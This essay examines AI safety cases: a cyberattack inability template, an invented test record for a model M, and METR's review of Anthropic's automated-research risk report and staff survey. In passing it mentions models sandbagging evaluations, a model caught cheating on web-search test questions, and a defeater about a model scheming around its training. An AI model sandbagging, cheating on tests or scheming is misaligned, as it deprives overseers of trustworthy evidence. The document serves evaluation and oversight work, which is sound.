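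The developer has to show that the model cannot help the non-expert reach the next level, that of a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. A model could therefore make the non-expert noticeably more skilled and still pass. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also covers only more skilful attacks, not attacks that are merely more frequent or larger.

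Developers should test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. If an AI model cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with harder ones. A side-claim covers the selection of risk models, and outside experts can provide evidence for it. The defeater for this side-claim is that governments may keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may need help from national cybersecurity authorities.

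A developer cannot test a model by letting an amateur attack a real power station with its help, so it uses proxy tasks, which are practical problems on which success correlates with success in the real activity. The template has one suite of tasks for finding weaknesses and another for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters.

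The developer has to defend both the choice of tasks and the passing score. Experiments with people of known skill can show what an unaided apprentice would score, though study volunteers may not behave like determined criminals. One defeater in the template is that a company hoping to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on.

Goemans and colleagues treat the tasks as adequate if failing either suite would be enough to rule out the risk model. This looks too generous, because an attacker can exploit a published weakness without discovering one. A careful developer would therefore write a separate argument step for each suite.

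After choosing the tasks, the developer chooses evaluation settings. The model can attempt the tasks alone or with occasional hints from a person, or people can attempt them with and without the model. A risk may show up in one setting but not another. For example, a model in a chat window may not help an amateur much, while an attacker with programming skills could build the same model into an automated tool.

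The developer now reaches the first claim that a result can settle, such as that the system scored no higher than the apprentice level on the discovery suite. A side-claim is that the testers brought out the model's full relevant ability. This could be false because they did not try hard enough or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Training the model on worked solutions before the test provides some protection against both. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in then-current models, but a developer who uses the template now would need new evidence for that.

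### An evidence record for one branch

Suppose M's developer uses the template and reaches this claim: "In automated tests with hints from a technical non-expert, M scores below a cybersecurity apprentice on the discovery suite." The numbers, dates and other details below are invented.

| Entry | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Claim supported | M scores below an apprentice on the discovery suite, with hints from a technical non-expert |
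| Model version | Third build of M, with its training to refuse harmful requests removed |
| Test dates | 10 to 21 March |
| Setting | M works automatically; six data analysts without security training give hints |
| Elicitation | The testers trained M on 200 solved practice problems, gave it a web browser and coding tools, and improved the prompts until two rounds in a row brought no gain |
| Sample size | 50 challenges with 10 attempts at each, 500 attempts in all |
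| Scoring | M solves a challenge if any of the 10 attempts succeeds |
| Human comparison | 12 apprentices, using only internet search, solved 21 of the 50 on average (42%); 12 technical non-experts solved 6 (12%) |
| Result | M solved 11 of the 50 (22%), with a 95% interval of 13% to 35% |
| Threshold | The upper end of the interval must be below 42%; the developer set this rule on 20 February |
| What would overturn the claim | 15 or more solved challenges |
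| Assumptions | The challenges resemble work on real infrastructure; attackers do not have much better training data than the testers |
| Independent check | An engineer from another team read 60 transcripts and found one failure caused by a software fault; M failed again on the rerun |
| When to test again | A new build, a major improvement in agent software, or 21 September, whichever comes first |
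| Who may see what | Public: this record. External reviewer: the challenges and all transcripts. Developer's security staff: everything, including the practice problems |

The interval reflects the limited number of challenges. M solved 22% of these 50, but its score on a much larger set of similar problems could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 35%. The rule uses the upper end, so M passes. With 14 solved challenges the upper end would be just under 42%, and with 15 it would be about 44%. M could therefore have solved only three more challenges and still passed, a much smaller margin than a reader would infer from comparing 22% with 42%.

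The developer removed M's refusals because the claim has to hold without safeguards. This deliberate difference between the tested and public models makes the test stricter. An unintended difference, such as a public release from a later build with better coding skills, could make it less strict.

A reviewer could question a few entries. Twelve apprentices are a small group, so a second group might average 17 or 25. The comparison also omits AI tools, although Goemans and colleagues define an apprentice as someone with access to commercial AI models. Apprentices with these tools would probably score higher, so the 42% threshold is probably stricter than their definition requires.

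A developer that already reports its biological tests under STREAM will recognise most of these entries. The last row adds a separate level of access for each item, so the developer can publish the sample size and threshold but withhold the challenges, which would lose their value if they leaked into a model's training data.

### A claim without an argument step

Feakins and colleagues object to how the template treats novel attacks. The diagram connects the claim that the system poses no risk of such attacks to evidence, with no argument in between. They think this omits a core part of safety case notation, the argument that explains and justifies a claim.

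The objection overstates what the rules require. Adelard describes the argument element in CAE as optional. An author may leave it out when the approach is straightforward or the intended readers understand it well. GSN also allows a direct arrow from a goal to a solution.

Goemans and colleagues attach three kinds of evidence to the claim. The first shows that the developer monitors how people use the model and watches for new threats. The second is a protocol for revising the safety case when something changes, and the third is an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. This evidence concerns how the developer would respond to a novel attack, and doesn't show that the model poses no risk of one.

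Leaving out the claims that connect a conclusion to its evidence is an error SCSC calls "jumping" to a solution. Its example is a claim that a plant has several independent layers of protection, with only the plant's design offered as evidence. The remedy is to add the missing claims.

The article's text explains the reasoning, but readers cannot work it out from the diagram alone. Nobody can list and test attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer must watch for them after release. The text also gives two defeaters: harm could spread faster than the monitoring team can react, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

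Writing out the argument step exposes a larger problem with the claim. The step would have to be something like "the developer would detect and stop a novel attack before it caused unacceptable harm". That is an argument about safeguards, whereas the claim about conventional attacks is supposed to hold without any. The top claim of the inability template thus depends partly on a working safeguard. If the developer lets people download the model, nobody can recall the copies, and this branch of the argument largely fails. Feakins and colleagues identified the right weakness, but adding a box to the diagram would not fix it. The developer would need to reword the claim and supply evidence that detection and withdrawal would be fast enough.

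### When a link goes stale

A link can fail even when nobody has changed the claim or the record. The simplest cause is a new version of the model. The record for M accurately describes the third build, but the public received the fifth. Hawkins and colleagues list accidentally testing the wrong version among the ordinary ways that software evidence fails. With AI models, testers can easily test the wrong version without anyone making a mistake, because developers keep training the model during testing.

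The developer could repeat all 500 attempts on the fifth build. If that would take too long, it could add a claim that the fifth build is no better than the third at finding weaknesses, and support that claim with separate evidence. Lee and colleagues caution that arguments from similarity weaken as systems become less alike, so the developer would have to say what changed between the builds. Additional training on computer code, for example, would weaken the claim.

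A quick partial rerun may not be enough to renew the link. If the fifth build solved 3 of 10 challenges drawn from the suite, the 95% interval for its solve rate would run from about 11% to 60%, well past the 42% threshold.

Companies that build on somebody else's model have less control over it. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may change its model without notice, so the company cannot assume that it is running the version it assessed. A company that holds the model file could use the file's cryptographic fingerprint to detect a mismatch automatically.

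Saturation is harder to notice. A test saturates when a model scores so close to the maximum that the result no longer separates different levels of ability. Suppose the developer's next model, N, solves 49 of the 50 challenges. The claim that N scores below an apprentice is then false. The developer might instead make a claim about cybersecurity practitioners, who have three to ten years of experience. But if practitioners also solve 48 or 49, the suite cannot show whether N is at their level or far above it, and the developer needs harder challenges.

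Saturation also makes comparisons between versions unreliable. If two builds both solve 49 challenges, their scores would appear to strongly support a claim that the new build is "no better", even if it could break into systems that defeat the old one.

A saturated suite can undermine claims higher in the chain. In the template, a developer may concentrate on the easiest risk models because an AI model that fails at those is unlikely to succeed at harder attacks. If the AI model succeeds at the easy ones, that inference no longer holds, and every harder risk model needs its own evidence. Replacing only the saturated suite would leave those gaps.

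Finally, better agent software could help M solve more challenges next year than it solved in the March tests. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for signs of such improvements, although some people will keep their methods private. A threshold with a safety margin helps, but M's margin of three challenges would cover only a small improvement.

### Updating the chain

Work on "dynamic" safety cases treats these changes as routine. Lee and colleagues build on earlier proposals to connect safety claims with live measurements, so that a new test result updates the safety case instead of sitting in a separate file. Combined with the protocols of Goemans and colleagues and the advice from SCSC on weakened claims, the procedure looks like this:

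1. For each evidence record, the developer lists the events that would require a new check.
2. When one of these events occurs, staff mark the record as out of date and follow the links upwards to find every claim that depends on it. One record may support several.
3. They repeat the test, replace it with a better one, or reword the lowest claim to match what the evidence still shows.
4. They review each claim above, and its argument step, until they reach one that the change does not affect.
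5. If the change reaches the conclusion, the people who approved the release decide again. In an urgent case they first use the emergency protocol, which may mean taking the model offline.
6. Staff keep the old version and record what changed and why.

For M, the fifth build would trigger this process. Staff would mark the March record, trace it up to the claim about the discovery suite, and from there to the claims about technical non-experts and conventional attacks. If M solved 12 challenges in a full rerun, they would update the record and stop. If it solved 16, the discovery claim would fail, and staff would have to decide whether the exploitation suite alone could support the claim about non-experts and, if not, whether to keep offering M.

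Lee and colleagues propose three connected tools. A "builder" imports risk assessments, adds the results of tests and monitoring, and keeps each version of the safety case. Outside reviewers use a "validator" to verify the evidence and check that safeguards still work. A "registry" stores the verified versions so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes over time.

The people who run a system after release may not be the ones who wrote its safety case. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes operational claim points for this situation. Like assurance claim points, these are marks on the main argument that link to a separate one, here about safety in operation. For M, a mark on the claim about novel attacks could link to the monitoring team's argument that it would notice an attack in time. If the team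 lost half its staff, someone could follow the link back to see which claim was now in doubt.

Feakins and colleagues would start earlier, and they criticise much of the work on frontier AI for treating the safety case as a justification that developers write shortly before deployment. In their GSN example, they use separate arguments about development, deployment and the period afterwards to support the control of each danger. For dangerous biological knowledge, the development argument could cover decisions about the training data. A developer that works this way has a record of why it made each choice, and when it trains the next model, it can check whether those reasons still apply.

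Automation helps most with routine work, such as rerunning a test on every build, comparing the score with the threshold and listing the affected claims. It is much less reliable for deciding whether 50 capture-the-flag challenges still resemble attacking a power station, or whether last year's easiest risk model is still the easiest. Without scheduled expert review, a safety case could have up-to-date results on every link while its argument steps became obsolete.

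## Checking a chain when the evidence can be seen

A reviewer who can open the evidence behind a safety claim has six questions to answer, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. Does the pointer lead to the evidence?
2. Does the evidence record match the claim?
3. Could the test have come out the other way?
4. Does the argument step hold?
5. Are the assumptions sound?
6. Is anything missing?

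Opening a link takes minutes, while testing an assumption can take weeks, and there is no point arguing over what a result means before confirming what it was. The last question also needs some work at the start. A checklist of expected assumptions, like the one METR drew up for the pilot report, is most useful if the reviewer writes it before reading the developer's argument, because a fluent argument makes omissions harder to notice.

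METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is a useful real example. METR saw some evidence that the public did not, and it listed its disagreements one by one, so readers can usually tell which fact each disagreement is based on.

### Anthropic's argument about automated research

The review covers one danger from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that AI models could automate research and make progress dangerously fast. Anthropic feared that a government with a large enough lead in AI could gain disruptive military and surveillance power, and that a model with dangerous goals could use new technology to take control away from people. It rated the current risk of such a catastrophe "very low".

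Anthropic reached that rating in three steps. It claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report, could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. It treated AI research as an "early proxy" for the other fields because it understands AI research best. Finally, it judged that this inability was enough to consider the risk low for the time being.

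Anthropic supported the claim about Opus 4.6 mainly by comparing the model with an entry-level researcher at the company, since a model that cannot replace the most junior researchers presumably cannot replace the whole research staff. The report lists five sources of evidence: a set of public software problems, two internal suites of research tasks, a record of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and a survey of 16 technical staff.

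The survey asked respondents whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were asked to allow for improvements in the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks).

### Following the pointer

The risk report cites section 8.3.1 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 as its evidence. The pointer works, but it is too narrow, because section 8.3.1 contains only the survey and the other tests are in sections 8.3.2 to 8.3.5. A reader who went straight to 8.3.1 would also miss the comment just before it, where Anthropic calls the case for ruling out the entry-level threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

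A reviewer should also record which version of a linked document they read. Anthropic edited this system card on four dates between 6 February and 6 March 2026. One edit lowered a web-search score after better software detected the model cheating on three more questions. None of the listed changes concerns the survey, but the reviewer can confirm this only because Anthropic kept a changelog. Without one, a claim written in February could point to a result that had since changed.

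### Comparing the record with the claim

In the risk report, Anthropic summarised the survey in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The system card gives a longer account, in which 11 of the 16 respondents at first said that replacement was unlikely within three months, 3 said it was likely, and 2 said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

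METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the published sentence was therefore inaccurate. It proposed writing instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

The correction only changes the count from 0 of 16 to 0 of 15. But the person whose answer was missing was one of the few whose first response had pointed towards danger, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no".

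METR also found that the survey asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of the risk report. A respondent could doubt that modest improvements would be enough and still expect a large engineering effort to succeed, while the published wording seems to rule out both. METR classed this as a minor issue because the omission only slightly overstates the result.

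Accurate evidence can also be cited for the wrong claim. The risk report gives a score of 21.24 out of 45 on the hard software problems but no threshold. According to the system card, the threshold was 22.5, and the test is for a lower level of ability, completing software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A score just below that threshold is weak evidence of whether the model could replace a researcher.

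### Could the test have come out the other way?

A test supports a claim only if it would probably have given a different result had the claim been false. Anthropic needed evidence that the risk was very low, but the survey's lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who put the chance at 1% and a person who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. As METR noted, those answers alone are compatible with any level of risk from 0% to 50%.

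The wording may also have biased people towards that answer. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the level at which Anthropic's policy would call for stronger safeguards. The survey opened with a statement that staff answers were a main input to ruling that level "out or in". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the framing a minor issue and recommended neutral wording.

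Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, although some of the eleven whose answers implied less could also have misread the question. Contacting a few of the eleven as well would have made the procedure more even-handed. METR had no reason to think that anyone had been strongly pressured, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic also had not decided beforehand what result would count against its claim. It wrote that it had no prespecified threshold, and that it would expect a model with this ability to get "many affirmative responses". Readers can disagree about whether five of 16 is many, and a rule written down in advance would have settled the matter.

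The small sample adds some uncertainty. If the 16 had been a random selection of technical staff, zero positive answers would be compatible with up to about a fifth of the staff holding the opposite view. METR called the sample size a minor issue. It is less serious than the coarse answers, because a larger survey with the same answer options would still not have shown Anthropic whether respondents meant 1% or 45%.

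Barrett and colleagues describe a method from Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 for measuring how much a piece of evidence adds to the support for a claim. The reviewer estimates the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence, P(C), and again afterwards, P(C|E). The measure can be the difference between the two or the logarithm of their ratio. A high P(C|E) alone doesn't show that the evidence added much, because P(C) may already have been high.

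Some invented numbers show what this means for a survey. Suppose a reviewer is already 90% sure that a model cannot replace an entry-level researcher. Suppose also that a survey with coarse answers would give a reassuring result 95% of the time if the claim is true, and 70% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's confidence after a reassuring result is

(0.95 × 0.90) ÷ (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.92.

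The survey has raised confidence by about two percentage points. If a better survey gave false reassurance only 10% of the time, the same result would raise confidence to nearly 99%. METR suggests adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage, which would move a survey in that direction.

Anthropic surveyed its staff again in April for the Mythos Preview model. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, Zvi suggested asking whether Anthropic's results were inconsistent with the model being such a replacement, and he thought they were consistent with it. The question is given here as a commenter corrected it. Asking what a result is inconsistent with is a good habit for any reviewer, because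 people tend to ask only whether a result fits the claim.

Anthropic's automated tests, by contrast, could produce unfavorable results, and did. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on the second research suite, above the threshold of 0.6 at which Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule out entry-level ability. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in the other suite. In one of those tasks, it sped up a piece of software 427-fold, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic had set as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work.

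These scores do not show that the model could do a researcher's job, but they were no longer evidence that it could not. Anthropic acknowledged this, which left the survey as the main evidence. However, the system card is inconsistent about the role of the tests. In one passage Anthropic wrote that it did not use automated tests to rule out the ASL-4 level, but in another it called the first research suite "load-bearing". The second passage may be left over from an earlier model's card. A reviewer who finds such a conflict should ask the developer which statement is current before spending days on the tests.

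### From the result to the conclusion

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater, which help a reviewer say exactly what is wrong with an argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim. METR's complaints about the survey's answers and wording are undermining defeaters, while its most important complaint about the wider argument is an undercutting defeater.

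Anthropic inferred that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR objected that research could speed up enormously before full automation. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the direction. That could cause the dangers Anthropic described even if every survey answer was correct.

Anthropic had allowed for this possibility elsewhere in the report. Its industry-wide recommendations concern models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet that description, but most of its evidence was about replacing researchers. Barrett and colleagues' checklist includes this fault as equivocation, where a key term has a broader or stricter meaning in one part of an argument than in another.

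The evidence on acceleration itself was thin. Anthropic's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady over the past year. The median survey respondent thought that Opus 4.6 had doubled their own productivity. Reported gains that large require at least some explanation of why research was not speeding up dramatically. But these answers are no more reliable than the others in the survey, so a reviewer who distrusts the survey as reassurance should not rely on it as grounds for alarm.

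### Testing the assumptions

The survey is useful only if staff can judge what a model could do under better conditions. Drawing on its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR doubted that they could, especially when asked to estimate the upper limit of a model they had used only briefly. Anthropic disclosed that the answers were based partly on use of versions before the final one. METR asked Anthropic to report in future what kind of access participants had, and for how long.

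The choice of whom to survey also involves an assumption. Anthropic's earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time it included people from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that people with little experience of a model may not know what it can do. A developer could avoid this choice by surveying enough people from both groups to report their answers separately.

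Anthropic's broadest assumption is that AI research gives early warning about other fields. If models could automate weapons research first, a reassuring result about AI research would be weak evidence of safety. METR thought Anthropic was probably right but wanted it to make the argument explicitly. METR suggested comparing models with human experts in several fields, running randomised trials of how much AI helps, or collecting the impressions of experts who had tried to automate their own work. For fields where models are still very weak, simple test scores might be enough. METR did not investigate the assumption in depth because it lacked expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

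A reviewer will often lack the expertise to check an assumption. It is then useful to mark the assumption as unchecked and name the kind of expert who could check it.

### Looking for what is missing

Missing items are the hardest to find because no link leads to them. Barrett and colleagues suggest a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that its safety case has failed and works out the most likely reason. The team that wrote the case would search first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then outsiders. The critics would be explicitly assigned to find faults, much as a prosecutor argues against a defence lawyer.

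They give an example from outside AI, in which external reviewers of a missile defence system found that it might launch by accident. One person involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

In the Anthropic review, the main omission was how acceleration could lead to danger. METR also named evidence that could give earlier warning, such as changes over time in how efficiently algorithms use computing power, and spending on the various inputs to AI research.

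Some of the missing material would have helped Anthropic's case. Anthropic had privately given METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made and an analysis of how staff used its models. METR said this was meaningful additional evidence of lower risk, but not enough to make outside evidence unnecessary. So a gap in a public report does not always mean the developer has something to hide.

### What each layer of access revealed

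The table sorts the facts about the survey by where a reader could have found them before METR published its review.

| Source | Who could see it | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Everyone | No participant believed the model met the threshold; some use was of earlier versions |
| System card | Everyone, by following the link | First answers were 11 unlikely, 3 likely and 2 already possible; Anthropic contacted the five; it had set no threshold in advance |
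| Survey questions and correspondence | METR | The lowest answer covered everything under 50%; the question said "modest"; the title and table label leaned one way; one of the five never directly answered |
| The follow-up conversations | Anthropic | What the five people said; METR received only summaries |

Five of the 16 had first answered differently, which should have worried readers more than anything else. This was already public, one link below the sentence that seemed to rule it out. Readers using only public sources could also have noticed that the question was about a probability above 50%, so a "no" might mean 40%. They could not have known that the survey had no lower option, or that one of the 16 answers was missing.

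METR's access did not extend to the last row, so it could not rule out that the follow-up conversations had influenced people. A reviewer should state such limits next to the finding they affect, as METR did.

### Three separate judgements

METR did not give the report a single grade. It picked out five claims and asked up to three questions about each:

- Adequacy of information: has the developer explained its evidence clearly, or would a little more disclosure remove an ambiguity?
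- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and does the developer present the evidence as no stronger than it is?
- Agreement: does METR believe the claim, on the basis of this report or of other sources?

METR used three ratings for information and rigour. "Sufficient" allows for minor issues. A "significant" issue adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the report's key conclusion. A "critical" issue would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. It rated the three main claims as follows.

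| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, with AI research as the proxy | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The ratings of "sufficient" for information depend on corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make to its risk report. METR published two versions of its review, and only the updated one took account of those corrections. The original covered the risk report as Anthropic first published it, and counted the missing answer as a significant information issue. When METR (2026) released the two versions, it advised readers to refer to the original.

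METR agreed with the conclusion despite being uncertain about a step that leads to it, because it had other reasons to agree. It had tested Opus 4.6 on software tasks itself, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that the risk was very low, but that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

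Assurance 2.0 makes a similar distinction. When a reviewer sustains a doubt about a step, the claims above it usually become "unsupported" rather than "false", so they need a better argument, whereas a false claim would need a different decision.

Most of METR's outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. The months of public use that reassured people in May could not have justified the release. The absence of public reports is also imperfect evidence, since a company that had automated much of its own research might not announce it.

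Outside evidence also affected the severity ratings. METR said that without this evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. Readers who see only the "significant" rating could therefore underestimate how weak the report was on its own. A reviewer could prevent this by rating each issue twice, once using only the developer's evidence and once using everything the reviewer knows.

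### How doubt adds up

Barrett and colleagues treated the seven components of their hacking example as independent when they multiplied their probabilities. If a chain depends on ten independent steps, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%.

If the steps are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. To see why, picture 1,000 such chains, with each step failing in 50 of them.

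- If the ten steps always fail in the same 50 chains, the other 950 are sound, which is 95%.
- If no two steps ever fail in the same chain, the failures ruin 10 × 50 = 500 chains, which leaves 50%.
- If the failures fall at random, some chains have several and about 600 have none.

Steps in a chain fail together when their failures have a common cause. If M's developer ran all its tests on the third build but released the fifth, that one mistake could undermine every record. Less often, one failure rules out another. For instance, M's long exercises cannot be both easier and harder than a real network.

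An assessor can also estimate how likely each step is to hold given that all the earlier ones do. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole chain holds, whether or not the steps are independent. Two assessors who both write "95%" may mean different things, so each should say whether the figure assumes that the earlier steps hold.

Barrett and colleagues use two methods from Assurance 2.0. The product method multiplies the probabilities. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the total doubt from one, where the doubt in each step is one minus the confidence in it. This gives the lower bound, 50% in the example. They list independence among the assumptions of the sum-of-doubts method, but the bound holds however the doubts are related.

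They tried both methods on the claim that a developer could detect a novel cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting the model down within one more. For illustration, they gave the evidence for these parts probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. After they added the doubts about the side-claims, the product method gave about 20%. The sum-of-doubts method gave a number below zero, which they rounded up to zero.

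The three parts are not fully independent. They might share a team and budget, and staff who finish the revision early have more time for the shutdown. The true figure could therefore be higher than 20%, but the calculation does not show by how much.

These numbers give the probability that every step in the argument holds, which can differ from the probability that the conclusion is true. If every step holds, the conclusion is true, but it may also be true when a step fails. Suppose a chain has a 60% chance of holding, and the conclusion would still have an 80% chance of being true if the chain broke. The conclusion is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 92% likely. Barrett and colleagues treat the supporting claims as both necessary and sufficient, so the two probabilities are equal in their calculation. They differ in METR's verdict on Opus 4.6, because METR's confidence came mostly from outside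 the chain.

Outside evidence helps most when it is of a different kind. Under Barrett and colleagues' formula, a second piece of evidence adds the most confidence when it would be surprising given the first alone, but expected if the claim is also true. Another staff survey with the same wording would add little to the first. METR's tests could have contradicted the survey, so their agreement with it added more confidence.

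The same arithmetic applies to the three steps in Anthropic's argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer is 80% confident in each step, namely that the survey's finding is right, that AI research is a good proxy, and that nothing short of full automation is dangerous. The chance that all three hold is 51% if they are independent. Otherwise it is between 40% and 80%, and never more than the reviewer's confidence in the weakest step.

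### Objections to the sums

Many safety specialists distrust these calculations. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods, five had no clear opinion, and one was positive. Some doubted that a single number could reliably represent a piece of qualitative evidence. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which can represent steps that depend on one another, and had found that experts could supply useful estimates.

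Graydon and Holloway examined the proposed methods and found that the inventors usually illustrated them with examples and did not test them in experiments or against past cases. Some methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is ready.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to escape this criticism because they apply numbers only to arguments that have already passed a check of their logic, and they make cautious assumptions. But they concede that the absolute figures mean little, partly because the starting probabilities are so uncertain. They would use the figures to compare versions of an argument or to find its weakest parts, and mainly for less critical systems. This is a large concession, because releasing a frontier model is a critical decision.

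Barrett and colleagues tried to make the starting probabilities less subjective with a form of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters.

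They then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the hacking template were to hold. The panel put seven between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training, at 19%. Ten repeat runs gave similar figures. Repeatability is useful, but copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The answers to forecasting questions eventually become known, but nobody may ever learn whether evaluators under commercial pressure chose tasks that the model would fail.

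A further objection is that multiplying the confidence in each step penalises careful authors. Suppose a developer splits one step with 95% confidence into five smaller steps, which makes the argument easier to understand. Even if each smaller step has 98% confidence, the product falls to about 90%. A developer with a numerical target could raise its score by merging steps or leaving out assumptions, which would defeat the purpose of writing a chain. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to adjust the figures upwards for extra rigour, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

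For these reasons, a regulator should not set a pass mark such as 95% for a whole safety case. The calculations are more useful for deciding where to work next. In the seven-day example, raising confidence in the detection step from 60% to 90% would lift the product of the three parts from 43% to 65%, while making the revision step certain would lift it only to 48%. The exact values are guesses, but detection would still come first even if they contained fairly large errors, so a reviewer with limited time would know to start there.

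## What a reader can check without seeing the evidence

A public reader can follow a link only as far as the developer has published. After that, the link leads to a redacted passage or an empty section. The reader can still compare a claim with its stated support, or one document with another, but cannot see the withheld result. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on such a result, because METR read the private version and later described part of what the public could not see.

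### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. The first is for Anthropic to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for its models to start improving twice as fast, making "as much progress in one year as one would see in two" at the earlier pace. In the second case, Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

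In August, Anthropic told the public that leading indicators (measures that change before finished models' test scores do) pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

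In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that "catastrophic risks from July 15th models were low". It also wrote of those models, "we think it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". "Plausible" is weaker than "likely", and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. METR and Anthropic differed over whether the public could tell how close Anthropic had come to its own threshold.

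"Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97 and would be equally true of 1.2. As an invented illustration, suppose the estimate's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true factor is above 2 is then 46% if the central estimate is 1.97, but only about 2% if it is 1.4. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower the 46% somewhat. Even so, the published phrase covers both cases, and a reader had no way to tell them apart.

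### What a perfect link would have shown

If Anthropic had linked that phrase to the right version of the evidence but blacked out the result, a reader could still see which indicator was measured, when, and which models were compared. The reader could then ask whether the measurement suits a threshold about the pace of progress, but wouldn't know about the 1.97, or that Anthropic itself thought a factor above 2 was plausible.

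One more entry, giving the result of 1.97 beside the decision rule of 2, would have let anyone see how narrow the margin was. Anthropic has a reason for withholding this kind of evidence, since it said of its redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". But it is hard to see how this number would help a competitor. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, yet the 1.97 appeared there. The figure may have been more sensitive in August than in November, but in that case Anthropic could have published a range.

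A careful reader could work out from the public text which claim mattered most to the conclusion. In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but it believed that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends" since then. That is close to accepting that the condition about automation was met. Judging by the public text, then, Anthropic was below its threshold mainly because the speed-up was too small. A reader could have seen in August that the size of the speed-up was critical, and asked for it, without knowing whether it was 1.2 or 1.97.

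### Checks that need only the public documents

Five checks are open to anyone with the published documents and some patience:

- Does every claim have some support attached?
- Does the named evidence concern the thing claimed?
- Is the conclusion stronger than its support?
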